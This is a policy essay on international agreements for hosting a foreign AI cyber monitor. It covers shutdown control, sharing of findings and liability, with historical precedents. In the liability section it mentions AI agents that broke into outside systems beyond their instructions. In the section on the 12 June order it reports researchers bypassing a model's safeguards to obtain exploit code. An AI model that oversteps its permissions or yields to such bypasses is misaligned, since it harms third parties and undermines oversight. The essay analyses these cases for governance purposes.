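Findings go to the host, but also to the wider American defence establishment, the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and private industry, according to GovCIO Media's *Cyber Command Finishes its First ‘Hunt Forward’ Operation in Latin America*. The agreements are mostly secret, so it is unclear whether a host sees everything first or can hold anything back. The teams that a host government invites in to find spies work for Rudd, who also directs the National Security Agency, which collects intelligence on foreign communications.

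More than 30 governments have nevertheless accepted the hunt teams, which is good evidence that fear of espionage does not always prevent a deal. But many of the known hosts are American allies or face a hostile neighbour, so their decisions are weaker evidence of how India or Brazil would respond. It is also unclear whether the teams already take AI systems abroad. Rudd wrote that an AI task force in the unit that conducts the hunts had pilot projects with operational effects, but did not say where.

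### American customs officers in foreign ports

Some hosts may want the right to operate their own system in the other country in return. The Container Security Initiative offers a similar reciprocal right, at least on paper. The United States launched the programme in January 2002, after the September 11 attacks, because it feared that terrorists would hide a weapon in a shipping container. American customs officers work in about 60 foreign ports, which handle more than 80% of the container cargo bound for the United States. They use shipping data to identify suspicious containers before loading and ask the host's customs service to examine them.

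The host's officers operate the scanners and open the containers. If they decline a request, the United States can block the container from being loaded or search it on arrival. Refusals and delays were common at first. The American government's audit office found that hosts had not inspected 28% of the containers referred to them by September 2004, for a variety of reasons. Both countries keep a veto, but the American officers cannot guarantee that anyone will check a particular container.

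Under the reciprocity clause, a partner may send its own customs officers to American ports to screen cargo bound for its territory. Canada and Japan did so, but most other partners have not, probably because they worry less about what arrives from America and would have to pay for the posts. The United States gave up little by granting the clause, and it let partner governments present the programme at home as an exchange between equals.

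An AI agreement could include a similar right, but letting the host install its own monitor in the home state's networks would be of little use if the host had no monitor. Posting the host's analysts to the developer's operations centre would help more, because they could watch how the company handled their country's data.

Ports also competed to join, because containers screened abroad could expect a smoother arrival and a port outside the programme risked losing business to one inside it. Several European governments signed separately with Washington, and the European Commission began legal proceedings against them because trade and customs agreements were a matter for the whole bloc. A joint agreement with the United States settled the dispute in April 2004. The Commission was in a similar position when organisations in seven EU countries were reportedly in line for Mythos while ENISA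 was still negotiating.

### South Korea, China and the missile-defence radar

A third country can object to a deployment even when the host and provider agree on everything. In July 2016 South Korea and the United States announced that they would station a THAAD battery, an American missile-defence system, in South Korea to protect it against North Korean missiles. China objected more to the radar than to the interceptors. The same type of radar can operate in a longer-range mode, which could have tracked missiles well inside China. American and South Korean officials said that this radar would stay in the shorter-range mode, but China had no way to check.

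China never officially admitted to imposing sanctions. But in early 2017 its authorities, usually citing fire safety, closed most of the supermarkets in China run by Lotte, the South Korean company that had given up a golf course for the site. Chinese travel agencies stopped selling group tours to South Korea. The number of Chinese visitors fell from about 8.1 million in 2016 to 4.2 million in 2017.

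The THAAD battery stayed, but on 30 October 2017 South Korea's foreign minister told parliament that the government was not considering further THAAD deployments, would not join an American regional missile-defence system and would not turn its security cooperation with the United States and Japan into a military alliance. The next day South Korea and China announced that they would restore normal relations. China had not got the system removed, but it had obtained statements about what South Korea would do next. The two sides later disagreed about whether these were binding promises or only a description of South Korea's policy.

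Most of the cost fell on South Korean businesses, while the United States owned and operated the battery. In the earlier worked example, there would be no bargaining range if a neighbour's retaliation was likely to cost the host more than $0.5 billion a year, unless the provider or its home state shared the loss.

An AI monitor would give neighbours similar grounds for suspicion. A monitor that only reads logs looks much the same from outside as one that also probes foreign servers, and a software update could add that ability faster than engineers could convert a radar.

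A milder dispute arose over the test-ban network. In January 1996 Russia demanded more monitoring near the nuclear powers' test sites, and China protested that its own site was already monitored more closely than the global average. American diplomats arranged to move a planned station in Kazakhstan closer to the Chinese border, which did not require China's explicit agreement, and another closer to the American test site. China signed the treaty that September. Unlike the THAAD radar, the station in Kazakhstan sends its data to a centre whose results China can also use, and it belongs to a network that monitors every country. The hosts of AI monitors could reduce suspicion by publishing what the system may do and barring it from scanning foreign networks, although neighbouring countries would still have to believe them.

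### Who pays when a third party is harmed

Suppose a monitor in one country traces an attack to a server in another and shuts the server down. The attackers had hijacked the server from a hospital, and patients suffer. The hospital might seek compensation from the developer, the host or the home state. Each could blame another, and states are usually immune from lawsuits in foreign courts.

Immunities in the facility agreement can make this worse. The test-ban model borrows the UN's immunity rules, which protect officials from harassment but can leave victims without a court to hear their claims. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and the epidemic killed about 10,000 people. The UN refused to compensate the victims, and American courts upheld its immunity.

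Space law has a better rule for victims. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a state that launches an object into space must pay for any damage it causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight, even if nobody was at fault. The launching state can avoid payment only to the extent that the claimant caused the damage deliberately or through gross negligence, and not at all if the launching state was breaking international law. For damage in space, the claimant must prove fault. A state that arranges a launch or provides the territory for it is also liable. A victim can claim the full amount from any of these states, which then divide the cost among themselves. If an AI treaty copied this rule, the hospital could claim from either the host or the home state without first finding out which made the mistake.

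The convention's best-known case involved Cosmos 954, a nuclear-powered Soviet surveillance satellite that broke up over northern Canada on 24 January 1978 and scattered radioactive debris across a vast area. Canada spent almost C$14 million on the search and clean-up and claimed about C$6 million, which covered only the extra costs. Although Canada did not have to prove negligence, the Soviet Union paid only C$3 million, in 1981, and did not accept liability. The convention provides for a claims commission when talks fail, but its decision is binding only if both states have agreed to that.

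Under the space rule, nobody had to establish why Cosmos 954 fell. An AI system might carry out its instructions in a harmful way when other ways were available, as the agents in the 2026 incidents did when they broke into outside systems. Under a rule based on fault, the developer could argue that it could not have foreseen the system's choice, and the host could argue that it had never authorised it. If both arguments succeeded, the hospital would get nothing. Under the space rule, the hospital would need to prove only that the system had caused the damage. The system's choice would still matter afterwards, when the developer and the two states divided the bill.

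General international law might also prevent a host from avoiding responsibility by blaming the system. Under Article 7 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for the conduct of its officials, and of bodies that exercise its authority, even when they exceed their instructions. A host that lets a monitor block traffic on the government's behalf might be responsible for the monitor's actions in the same way. But the drafters had people and institutions in mind, and it is uncertain how the rule applies to software.

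Under liability without fault, a developer that must pay for acts it cannot predict will charge more or refuse to supply countries with badly maintained networks. A cap on payments or a shared insurance fund would limit that risk, although a low cap would shift the loss back to the victims. Whichever rule the parties choose, they will need the system's records to divide the cost fairly, and the developer may hold the only full copy.

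### An illustrative AI facility agreement

The draft below is an illustration, and no government has proposed or adopted it. It is written for a monitor that reads network logs, reports threats and sometimes blocks them. The host, the home state and the developer would sign it. The time periods are placeholders for the parties to negotiate. Clauses 7 and 10 would place the greatest burden on the home state, which would give up some freedom to use its own export and intelligence laws and accept liability for a private company's product.

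1. Scope. The system may read the logs of the networks listed in Annex A. It may not read the contents of messages or files. It may report threats, and may block traffic only in the cases listed in Annex B.
2. Matters not mentioned. If this agreement does not mention an activity, the system may not carry it out until the host consents in writing.
3. Operators. The host's employees run the system. The developer's staff may visit with 14 days' notice, or sooner in an emergency if the host agrees. The host may refuse any individual.
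4. Ownership. The host owns the servers and the logs, and may inspect all equipment before installation. The developer owns the model.
5. Updates. The developer may repair existing functions immediately and must tell the host within 24 hours. An update that lets the system read new kinds of data or take new kinds of action must wait for the host's consent.
6. Findings. The host receives every finding first. Annex C lists who else receives it, and how soon.
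7. The home state. The home state will not order the developer to use the system to collect information about the host. It will give 12 months' notice before it withdraws permission to export the system or its updates.
8. Immunities and reciprocity. Visiting staff are immune from the host's courts for acts that this agreement permits. Their immunity does not prevent an injured person from claiming compensation. The host may station two analysts at the centre where the developer supports the system.
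9. Other countries. The system may not scan, enter or change computers outside the networks in Annex A. The parties will publish this clause and a general description of the system.
10. Damage to others. A third party that the system harms may claim full compensation from the host or the home state without proving fault. The developer repays them if the system exceeded its permissions. The host bears the cost if the system followed the host's instructions. The developer and the host must each keep complete records for five years.
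11. Duration and exit. The agreement lasts three years. The host may end it with 30 days' notice, and the developer with 12 months' notice. When it ends, the developer deletes its copies of the host's data and helps the host to move to another system.
12. Disputes. If the parties cannot settle a dispute within 60 days, an arbitrator whom they named at signing makes a binding decision. Until then, the system may do only what all of them accept that it may do.

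## Who can switch the system off

The illustrative agreement would require the home state to give a host 12 months' notice before withdrawing a monitor. That notice offers little protection if someone abroad can turn the monitor off with a single command. The parties have to decide who may start the system, update it, restrict its functions or users, and stop it. They can assign each power to a different party, but who can actually use these powers depends largely on where the model runs.

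| Where the model runs | Who can stop it | What the host has left when service ends |
|---|---|---|
| On computers of the developer or its cloud supplier | The developer at once, including on the home state's orders | Past findings, its own logs and any other tools it kept |
| On the host's computers, with an electronic permit that the developer must renew | The host at once, and the developer by not renewing | A working system until the permit expires |
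| On the host's computers, with no permit | Only the host | The last version delivered, without updates or support |

Members of Project Glasswing are in the weakest position because they use Mythos remotely. A host that runs its own copy keeps some protection after a cut-off.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two share one underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to trusted Glasswing partners. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

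The letter allowed exports only with a licence. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain one before any transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). He also threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

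Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, who could lawfully have kept using them. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws and every model it tested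 could write the same code.

The two sides also disagree about what happened before the letter. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic says it received a 90-minute ultimatum without technical details, according to an opinion article by Elly Rostoum for CEPA, a Washington think tank. American and British officials had both tested Fable's safeguards before its release. A host therefore cannot assume that a model will remain available just because its home state has tested it.

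The US government restored access in stages, starting with Americans. On 26 June it let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 "trusted" American organisations, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). On 30 June, 18 days after the order, Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, as quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day.

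Foreign Glasswing members still had to wait for Mythos after the licence requirement ended. Anthropic said it was continuing to coordinate with the US government on expanding access to them. The government evidently kept some influence over access without a formal order, which may help explain ENISA's long wait. Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request.

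Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but stops harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. It promised American agencies early access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside their evaluators, computing power for their research and prompt reports of serious misuse. Foreign customers had no part in the talks with Washington, although the new filter applied to them too.

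### The legal basis

The US Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately tell one company that it now needs an export licence. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

It is unclear whether the law allowed Lutnick's order. People who prompt Fable receive answers but never see the model's weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that treating this exchange as a release of technology is a considerable stretch. The Commerce Department explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as a release. The regulation Lutnick cited also concerns military intelligence users from specified countries, while his order covered foreigners everywhere.

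The Commerce Department could reply that a foreign laboratory can ask a model enough questions to train a copy on the answers. Rozenshtein found the legal authority plausible on its face. He also noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which the House thought necessary because the controls had not traditionally covered online software. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it.

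Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked the department what evidence it had for its decision, what would persuade it to restore access, and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that an "is informed" letter did not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. He said developers now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they bypassed the government's voluntary testing scheme (S&P Global, 2026).

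Anthropic complied with such an order within hours, as almost any American company would. A host might eventually show in court that the order was unlawful, but the lawsuit would probably last longer than the emergency in which the host needed the system.

### Reactions abroad

The order came three days before a G7 summit at Evian in France. The European Commission's spokesman said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen wrote that Europe was an economic opportunity, not a security risk, as News.at's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (2026) reports. Andrea Renda, a policy researcher in Brussels, told Fortune (2026) that the other six G7 governments were "quite annoyed and upset" that non-American users were treated differently.

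At the summit, G7 leaders discussed giving a limited number of "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, according to The Star's *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* reports that the partners could be countries or companies, and that leaders raised the idea mainly with Lutnick. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz said the technology's potential should be available to all countries, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). A trusted-partner scheme would make access easier for the chosen countries, but if Washington decided who was trusted, it could also remove them later.

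European researchers saw the shutdown as a warning but disagreed about how to respond. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to build and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with Mythos or Fable and should secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. A contract with Anthropic alone would have been useless on 12 June, but the trade threats strengthen Röttger's proposal because they would put pressure on the government that issued the order.

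### GPS and Galileo

Europe made a similar choice about satellite navigation. From 1990 the US military deliberately added errors to the civilian signal of its Global Positioning System (GPS), which limited civilian receivers to an accuracy of about 100 metres. Like Anthropic, the military could not sort users by nationality, so American sailors and hikers got the poorer signal too. The military turned the errors off during the Gulf War because it had too few military receivers and many of its troops were using civilian ones.

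In May 2000, President Clinton ended the US practice of deliberately degrading civilian GPS signals, and civilian accuracy improved roughly tenfold. The satellites could still degrade the signal, so at first users had only a promise that the United States would not do so. In 2007 the United States announced that it would buy its next generation of satellites without this capability, which made the promise much harder to reverse. It can still jam GPS within a region during a war.

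The EU did not want to rely on American policy and approved its own system, Galileo, in March 2002. The Pentagon objected, partly because Galileo's planned frequencies overlapped with a new American military signal. American forces could not have jammed an enemy's use of Galileo without also jamming themselves. Under an agreement signed in June 2004, the EU moved its signal and the two sides made their civilian signals compatible. Each kept control of its own satellites, and phones now use both systems.

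The arrangement helped in July 2019, when Galileo's services failed for about six days and receivers fell back on GPS. A second system controlled by someone else can therefore protect users against technical failures as well as political decisions.

Galileo is less encouraging as a model for building a European rival to Mythos. Its first services began in December 2016, almost 15 years after the EU approved it, and it cost roughly €10 billion. A navigation satellite can work for more than a decade, but Anthropic released Mythos 5 about two months after introducing its predecessor, Mythos Preview, in April 2026. European frontier AI would cost hundreds of billions of euros by the Commission's estimate, and the spending would have to continue.

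Governments could apply a less demanding lesson from the 2004 agreement by agreeing on common formats for logs, alerts and commands, so that a host could quickly replace one monitor with another. The home state would lose little security, because common formats do not reveal how a model works. But it would lose some bargaining power, because a host that can change suppliers is harder to pressure when its contract comes up for renewal.

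When countries share a system, somebody is still in charge of it. Britain helped build the Galileo satellite navigation system, but lost access to its encrypted service for governments after leaving the EU.

### Dual keys and the right to use

Nuclear weapons in allied countries are the best-known case of shared control. Between 1959 and 1963, Britain hosted 60 American Thor missiles under a dual-key arrangement. A British officer's key started the launch and an American officer's key armed the warhead, so neither country alone could carry out a nuclear attack with the missiles.

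The United States still keeps an estimated 100 nuclear bombs at bases in Europe. American troops guard them, and coded locks prevent anyone from using them without authority from Washington. In a war, pilots from several host countries could drop the bombs, but only if the American president released them and the pilots' own government let its aircraft fly.

Dual key therefore gives a host a veto, but not a right to act when its partner refuses. No host of American nuclear weapons has such a right. A veto may satisfy a government hosting nuclear weapons because its greatest fear is an unwanted launch. A country that relies on an AI monitor has reason to fear instead that the system will stop when it is needed.

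Suppose two parties each wrongly refuse a necessary action 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If both must approve, the system fails to take 1 − 0.9² = 19% of necessary actions. If one approval is enough, it fails to take only 0.1² = 1%. If each party also wrongly approves 10% of harmful actions, a system that needs both approvals carries out 1% of them, and a system that needs only one carries out 19%.

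Requiring two approvals suits rare and dangerous actions, such as wiping a server, but works poorly for routine blocking because an attack may be over before a second official responds. Ending the whole service should follow a different rule from blocking a single connection. If both governments must agree to end the service, the host has something close to a right to use the system, and its partner cannot withdraw it alone.

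A government may have a veto but no physical means of enforcing it. When American cruise missiles came to Britain in 1983, the British government had a promise that the two countries would decide jointly on their use, but it had no key with which to block a launch. Margaret Thatcher later wrote that Britain could have had one if it had bought the missiles, but that her government preferred to spend the money elsewhere.

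### Location checks and the H20 dispute

A government normally doesn't know where chips are once they have been exported. In May 2025 the American senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act to stop chips from being smuggled to China. The act would require exporters to equip advanced AI chips with a way to verify their location. In July the Trump administration's AI Action Plan also recommended exploring such checks.

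One method of locating a chip measures how quickly it answers. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that answers within t seconds can be no more than 100,000 × t kilometres away by fibre. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within two milliseconds, it is within about 200 kilometres of the server and therefore outside China. A smuggler can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip look further away. The method fails if somebody extracts the secret key and puts it in another device near the server.

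A location check gives a chip a secret identity and regular contact with an outside server. The check itself does not switch anything off, but a designer could use these two features to make the chip stop working when it failed a check. A buyer would find it hard to confirm that nobody had done this.

China raised this suspicion in 2025 about the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to meet American limits on sales to China. Washington restricted the H20 in April and told Nvidia in July that it would allow sales again. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the chip and provide documents. The agency cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later, its chief security officer argued that a built-in kill switch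 would be a gift to hackers.

Chinese regulators published no technical evidence of a back door, and they had a commercial reason to discourage purchases of the H20, because Beijing wanted companies to buy Chinese chips. The dispute is therefore weak evidence about the chip itself, but better evidence of how a proposed control can damage trust in products that do not contain it. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had developed location software that customers could choose to install. Because the software is optional, it is easier to sell, but smugglers will not install it.

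### Chips under joint control

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would let several states, instead of one, control the rules that govern an AI chip. James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple described the idea in a series of papers in 2025. A secure processor beside the chip would check each computing job against these rules, and a protective enclosure would disable the chip if anyone tried to open the enclosure. Outsiders could inspect the design, and the rules could change only if enough of the participating states signed the change electronically.

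If n states hold keys and a change needs m signatures, n − m + 1 states can block it by refusing to sign. With five states and a threshold of four, any two can block a new rule. If the threshold were three, blocking a rule would take three states, so three states could impose a rule on the other two. The United States and China would each presumably want a veto, and smaller hosts would then depend on the two agreeing.

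The effect of blocking depends on what happens when too few states sign. If the chips keep following the old rules, two states out of five can only prevent a change. But if the chips need a new permit every month, the same two states can shut all of them down by withholding their signatures. A host should read the expiry rule at least as carefully as the voting rule.

The five states could approve a rule that lets the host's chips run the monitor until four of them withdraw permission. The home state could not then end the service alone. It would have to accept that the monitor might keep running even after it came to see the monitor as dangerous, and that its partners might leak or misuse what they learned about the chips.

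No state has put FlexHEG into operation. The enclosure would have to resist a government that possessed the chip and had a well-equipped laboratory, which is much harder than resisting a thief with little time. The manufacturer could also hide a weakness in the chip that is absent from the published design. Most chips already in data centres lack the necessary parts, so a host would have to wait for new ones or buy additional equipment.

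### What the remedies cost the home state

A host can ask for a notice period, a local copy of the model, weights held in escrow or a joint key. Each protects the host by limiting the home state's freedom to stop a danger.

A notice period gives the host time to find every tool that depends on the model, move the work elsewhere and test the replacement. But it also keeps a model that the home state considers dangerous in use until the period ends. If the Amazon report had been as serious as Sacks said, no American government would have waited 12 months. An emergency exception would therefore be hard to avoid, but the host could ask for a time limit on it. With a limit of 14 days, foreign users would have regained both models on 26 June, the day Washington readmitted only American organisations. The home state would take a smaller risk if the limit covered only a few hundred vetted government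 defenders and let it keep the public out for longer.

Local hosting protects the host from a command sent to a foreign data centre. It is also the most dangerous option for the home state, because nobody can recall stolen weights and a thief could remove the model's safeguards. The developer would also no longer see misuse. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to bypass its safeguards, which it could not easily do on a foreign ministry's computers.

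The law would favour the home state until a copy of the weights was delivered. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest case for export controls, since they are the technology itself. If a host demanded a local copy, Washington's legal authority would therefore be much less open to dispute, and the copy would need a licence before delivery. After delivery, Washington could punish the developer and stop the updates, but it could not easily switch off the copy.

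In escrow, a third party keeps an encrypted copy of the weights and releases it if the developer or the home state ends the service under agreed conditions. Companies have long used similar arrangements for ordinary software. An American escrow agent would have to obey an order like the 12 June order, and depositing the weights with a foreign agent would itself be an export. The developer would also have to deposit each new version, and the host would need computers and staff ready to run it.

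The parties could divide the decryption key among the host, the home state and a neutral country so that any two could release the weights. The host could not then release them alone, but it and the neutral country could do so without the home state's consent. The home state's protection would therefore depend on the choice of neutral country, and the weights could still be stolen from another storage site.

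Joint keys, which require both governments to approve a shutdown, can prevent the home state from ending the service by itself. But a compromised system could keep running while the two governments argue. To avoid this, the governments could let either side pause the system for 72 hours but require both to end it permanently. They would need to limit how often each side can do this, because a party that could order one pause after another could keep the system off indefinitely. One pause every 90 days would leave the host unprotected for at most about 3% of the time. A joint key must also control the machine the model runs on, so it gives little protection if that machine is in an American data centre whose operator must obey Washington.

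A host that Washington trusts fairly well might be more likely to reach a deal if it asked for less. It could use the newest model remotely, with emergency suspensions limited to 14 days, and keep an older or narrower model on its own computers as a backup during a suspension. Thieves would gain less from the older weights, especially if open models had already caught up.

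## Who receives what the system finds

Where a model runs affects who can read its findings as well as who can switch it off. A monitor on the host's own computers can send its alerts to the host alone, whereas Anthropic may be able to see what ENISA finds with Mythos. Governments have reason to bargain hard over findings, because someone who knows of a flaw in a program can help repair it or break into computers that still run the faulty version.

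Findings from a monitor carry a further risk, because an alert about a real attack tends to contain both details of a software flaw and the host's logs. The logs show what machines the host has, which are out of date and which officials log in at night. The host will usually want the program's maker to learn of the flaw quickly, since it affects everyone who uses the program, but want nobody abroad to see the logs.

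### From discovery to repair

Suppose a government agency uses a borrowed model to examine hospital software made by a company in a third country. The model finds a flaw that would let an outsider read patients' files. Several parties could learn of it before the hospitals are safe.

| Step | Who may learn of the flaw |
|---|---|
| The model reports the flaw | The host, and the developer if the model runs on computers it can monitor |
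| A person confirms that the flaw is real | Outside specialists whom the host or developer hires |
| The host or developer decides whom to tell | The software maker, the home state, both or neither |
| The maker writes a repair | The maker's own government, if its law requires a report |
| The maker releases the repair | Everyone, including attackers, who can compare the old and new code to locate the flaw |
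| Hospitals install the repair | Nobody new, but hospitals that delay are now in greater danger |

Anthropic's search of open-source software shows how long the middle steps can take. Claude finds a possible flaw, outside security firms check it, and people then report it to the program's maintainers. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of repairs for 629 of them, about one in eight. That left the company with a list of almost 4,500 flaws that might still be open. It also tries not to report flaws faster than maintainers can handle them, so it may know of others it has not yet reported.

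According to Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, the company aims to publish details of serious flaws after 30 days and of other flaws after 45, or once a repair is out, unless it sees a compelling security reason not to. The company sets these targets and can change them. In June, the security firm VulnCheck complained that ten findings had passed what was then a 90-day limit without publication. Waiting may have protected people whose software had no repair yet, but it also left them unaware of the danger.

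Until May 2026, Glasswing partners had to keep their findings inside the programme. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic then let partners share them with regulators, maintainers and the public, provided they followed responsible-disclosure standards. If ENISA joined on those terms, it may tell national agencies what it finds.

Knowing about a flaw early is most useful when repairs are slow. Aspen Digital cites figures that attackers first use a flaw, on average, less than a day after it is published. For flaws that the American government lists as already exploited, the median time to complete a repair had risen from 32 days to 43. If the maker of the hospital software took 45 days to publish a repair and the hospitals took another 43 to install it, a party that had known from the start could have used the flaw for almost three months. AI also helps such a party act sooner.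 IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* reports that sophisticated attacks can take people days or weeks to write, but researchers have produced some in hours with older AI models.

### American, Chinese and European rules

In the United States, a government board decides whether to disclose flaws that federal agencies discover. The White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, a charter from 2017, favours telling the product's maker "absent a demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, police work or national security. The board includes the CIA, the FBI and the NSA as well as the Commerce Department. If it votes for disclosure, the maker should be told within seven business days when possible, according to EPIC's *White House Vulnerability Review Charter Provides Process for Disclosing Tech Flaws* (2017).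 Each year, officials must reconsider any decision to withhold a flaw, as *White House Releases New Charter for Disclosing Private Sector Cybersecurity Flaws* notes. The government reported that it had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, but did not report how many it withheld.

The charter covers federal agencies and their contractors. It does not require a developer to hand over what its model finds for other customers, but the developer may choose to tell an agency about a flaw. No foreign government sits on the board that would then consider it. A host that knows about a flaw can warn the product's maker directly, so it has more to fear from flaws that the developer reports to the U.S. government but not to the host.

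Since September 2021, makers of network products in China have had to report any security flaw to the country's industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about it, even if nobody has exploited it. The rules also forbid sharing details of an unpublished flaw with foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker.

A case in November 2021 showed how these rules can conflict with ordinary practice. A researcher at the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud told the Apache Software Foundation, an American non-profit, about a severe flaw in Log4j, a component of business software all over the world. The foundation maintains Log4j, so it was the natural body to tell. The Chinese ministry heard of the flaw from someone else about two weeks later and suspended its information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the reporting rule had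 probably contributed to a rise in Chinese hackers' use of unknown flaws. The rise came in the rule's first full year, but that is only circumstantial evidence.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report only severe incidents and flaws that attackers are already using. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) says this duty has applied since 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. Reports go through a single platform to ENISA and a national response team, which normally passes them to its counterparts in other member states. The European Commission says the national team may delay this for cybersecurity reasons in exceptional circumstances. Because the reporting requirement is narrow, European agencies don't accumulate a large store of unexploited flaws, which would attract thieves,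 but they may not learn of a flaw until someone has been harmed by it.

If a Chinese company made the hospital software and the host responsibly told it about the flaw, Beijing would probably know two days later, while European governments whose hospitals ran the same program might still know nothing. An agreement on an AI security system cannot override these laws, but it can set the order in which people learn of a flaw. It could give the host a few days to isolate its own copies of the program before telling the maker, and set a fixed deadline for doing so.

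### How the EU gained a say over its bank data

The closest precedent for sharing monitoring logs concerns SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between the world's banks. Shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury began ordering SWIFT to hand over messages so it could trace terrorists' money. SWIFT kept identical copies of its messages in Europe and the United States, so the Treasury could obtain records of European payments without asking any European government.

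American newspapers revealed the secret programme in June 2006. The Treasury published promises about its use of the data the following year, and the European Commission appointed someone to check them, but the EU still had no power to stop the transfers. It gained that power when SWIFT opened a new centre in Switzerland and, from 1 January 2010, stopped storing much of the European data in the United States, which then needed European cooperation to obtain it (European Commission 2010).

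EU governments signed an interim agreement on 30 November 2009, one day before the Lisbon Treaty gave the European Parliament a veto over such agreements. Parliament rejected it on 11 February 2010 by 378 votes to 196. The two sides negotiated again, and Parliament approved a revised version in July by 484 to 109, which took effect on 1 August. This fits Putnam's argument that a sceptical legislature can strengthen its negotiators' bargaining position, although the rejection worked only because the data had already moved.

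The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 13 July 2010* (2010) contains the full text. The Treasury sends each request to SWIFT and a copy to Europol, the EU's police agency. Europol checks that the request identifies the data, explains why the Treasury needs them, is as narrow as possible and leaves out the Single Euro Payments Area, which covers ordinary euro transfers within Europe. SWIFT may send the data to Washington only after Europol confirms this. An analyst there must have evidence linking a person to terrorism before searching for that person. Independent overseers, including one the Commission appoints, can watch searches as they happen and block them.

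### What the reviews found

Europol's check worked badly at first. In November 2010 its supervisory body, which represented national data protection authorities, inspected four requests and found them too abstract to check against the agreement. American officials had supplied other information orally, so the inspectors could not examine it. A joint review at about the same time still concluded that both sides were respecting the agreement. Alexander Alvaro, who had steered the agreement through Parliament, said members felt "betrayed", according to EDRi's *Implementation of the SWIFT agreement under review* (2011). Europol revised its procedure in March 2011.

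By 2019 the check had improved. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2019), examined six monthly requests and found that Europol handled them well overall. But Europol had not seen the Treasury's annual analysis of which data had proved useful, so it had to trust Washington's claim that the data were necessary. Nobody compared Europol's copy of a request with the one SWIFT received, so a mistake in Washington could have given SWIFT a broader order than Europol had approved.

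The European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022) covers the three years to November 2021. Europol spent about two days on each of 33 requests. The overseers in Washington checked all 29,807 searches, questioned 697 and blocked 114 as too broad. They blocked only about one search in 260, which could mean either that the analysts were careful or that the overseers were lenient. The review team looked closely at 20 searches and found no breach, but that is a small sample. Even if 14% of all searches had broken the rules, a random sample of that size would have contained no breach about 5% of the time.

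The reviewers had to sign non-disclosure agreements, and the Treasury read their report before publication to identify classified material. They said that secrecy had not hampered them, and they reported problems with deletion. In 2020 the Treasury found data that it should have deleted after five years. A copy that analysts could not search had survived a move to new storage, although independent auditors had watched the copying. The reviewers also received no assurance that the Treasury ever deleted messages that analysts had opened and closed without using.

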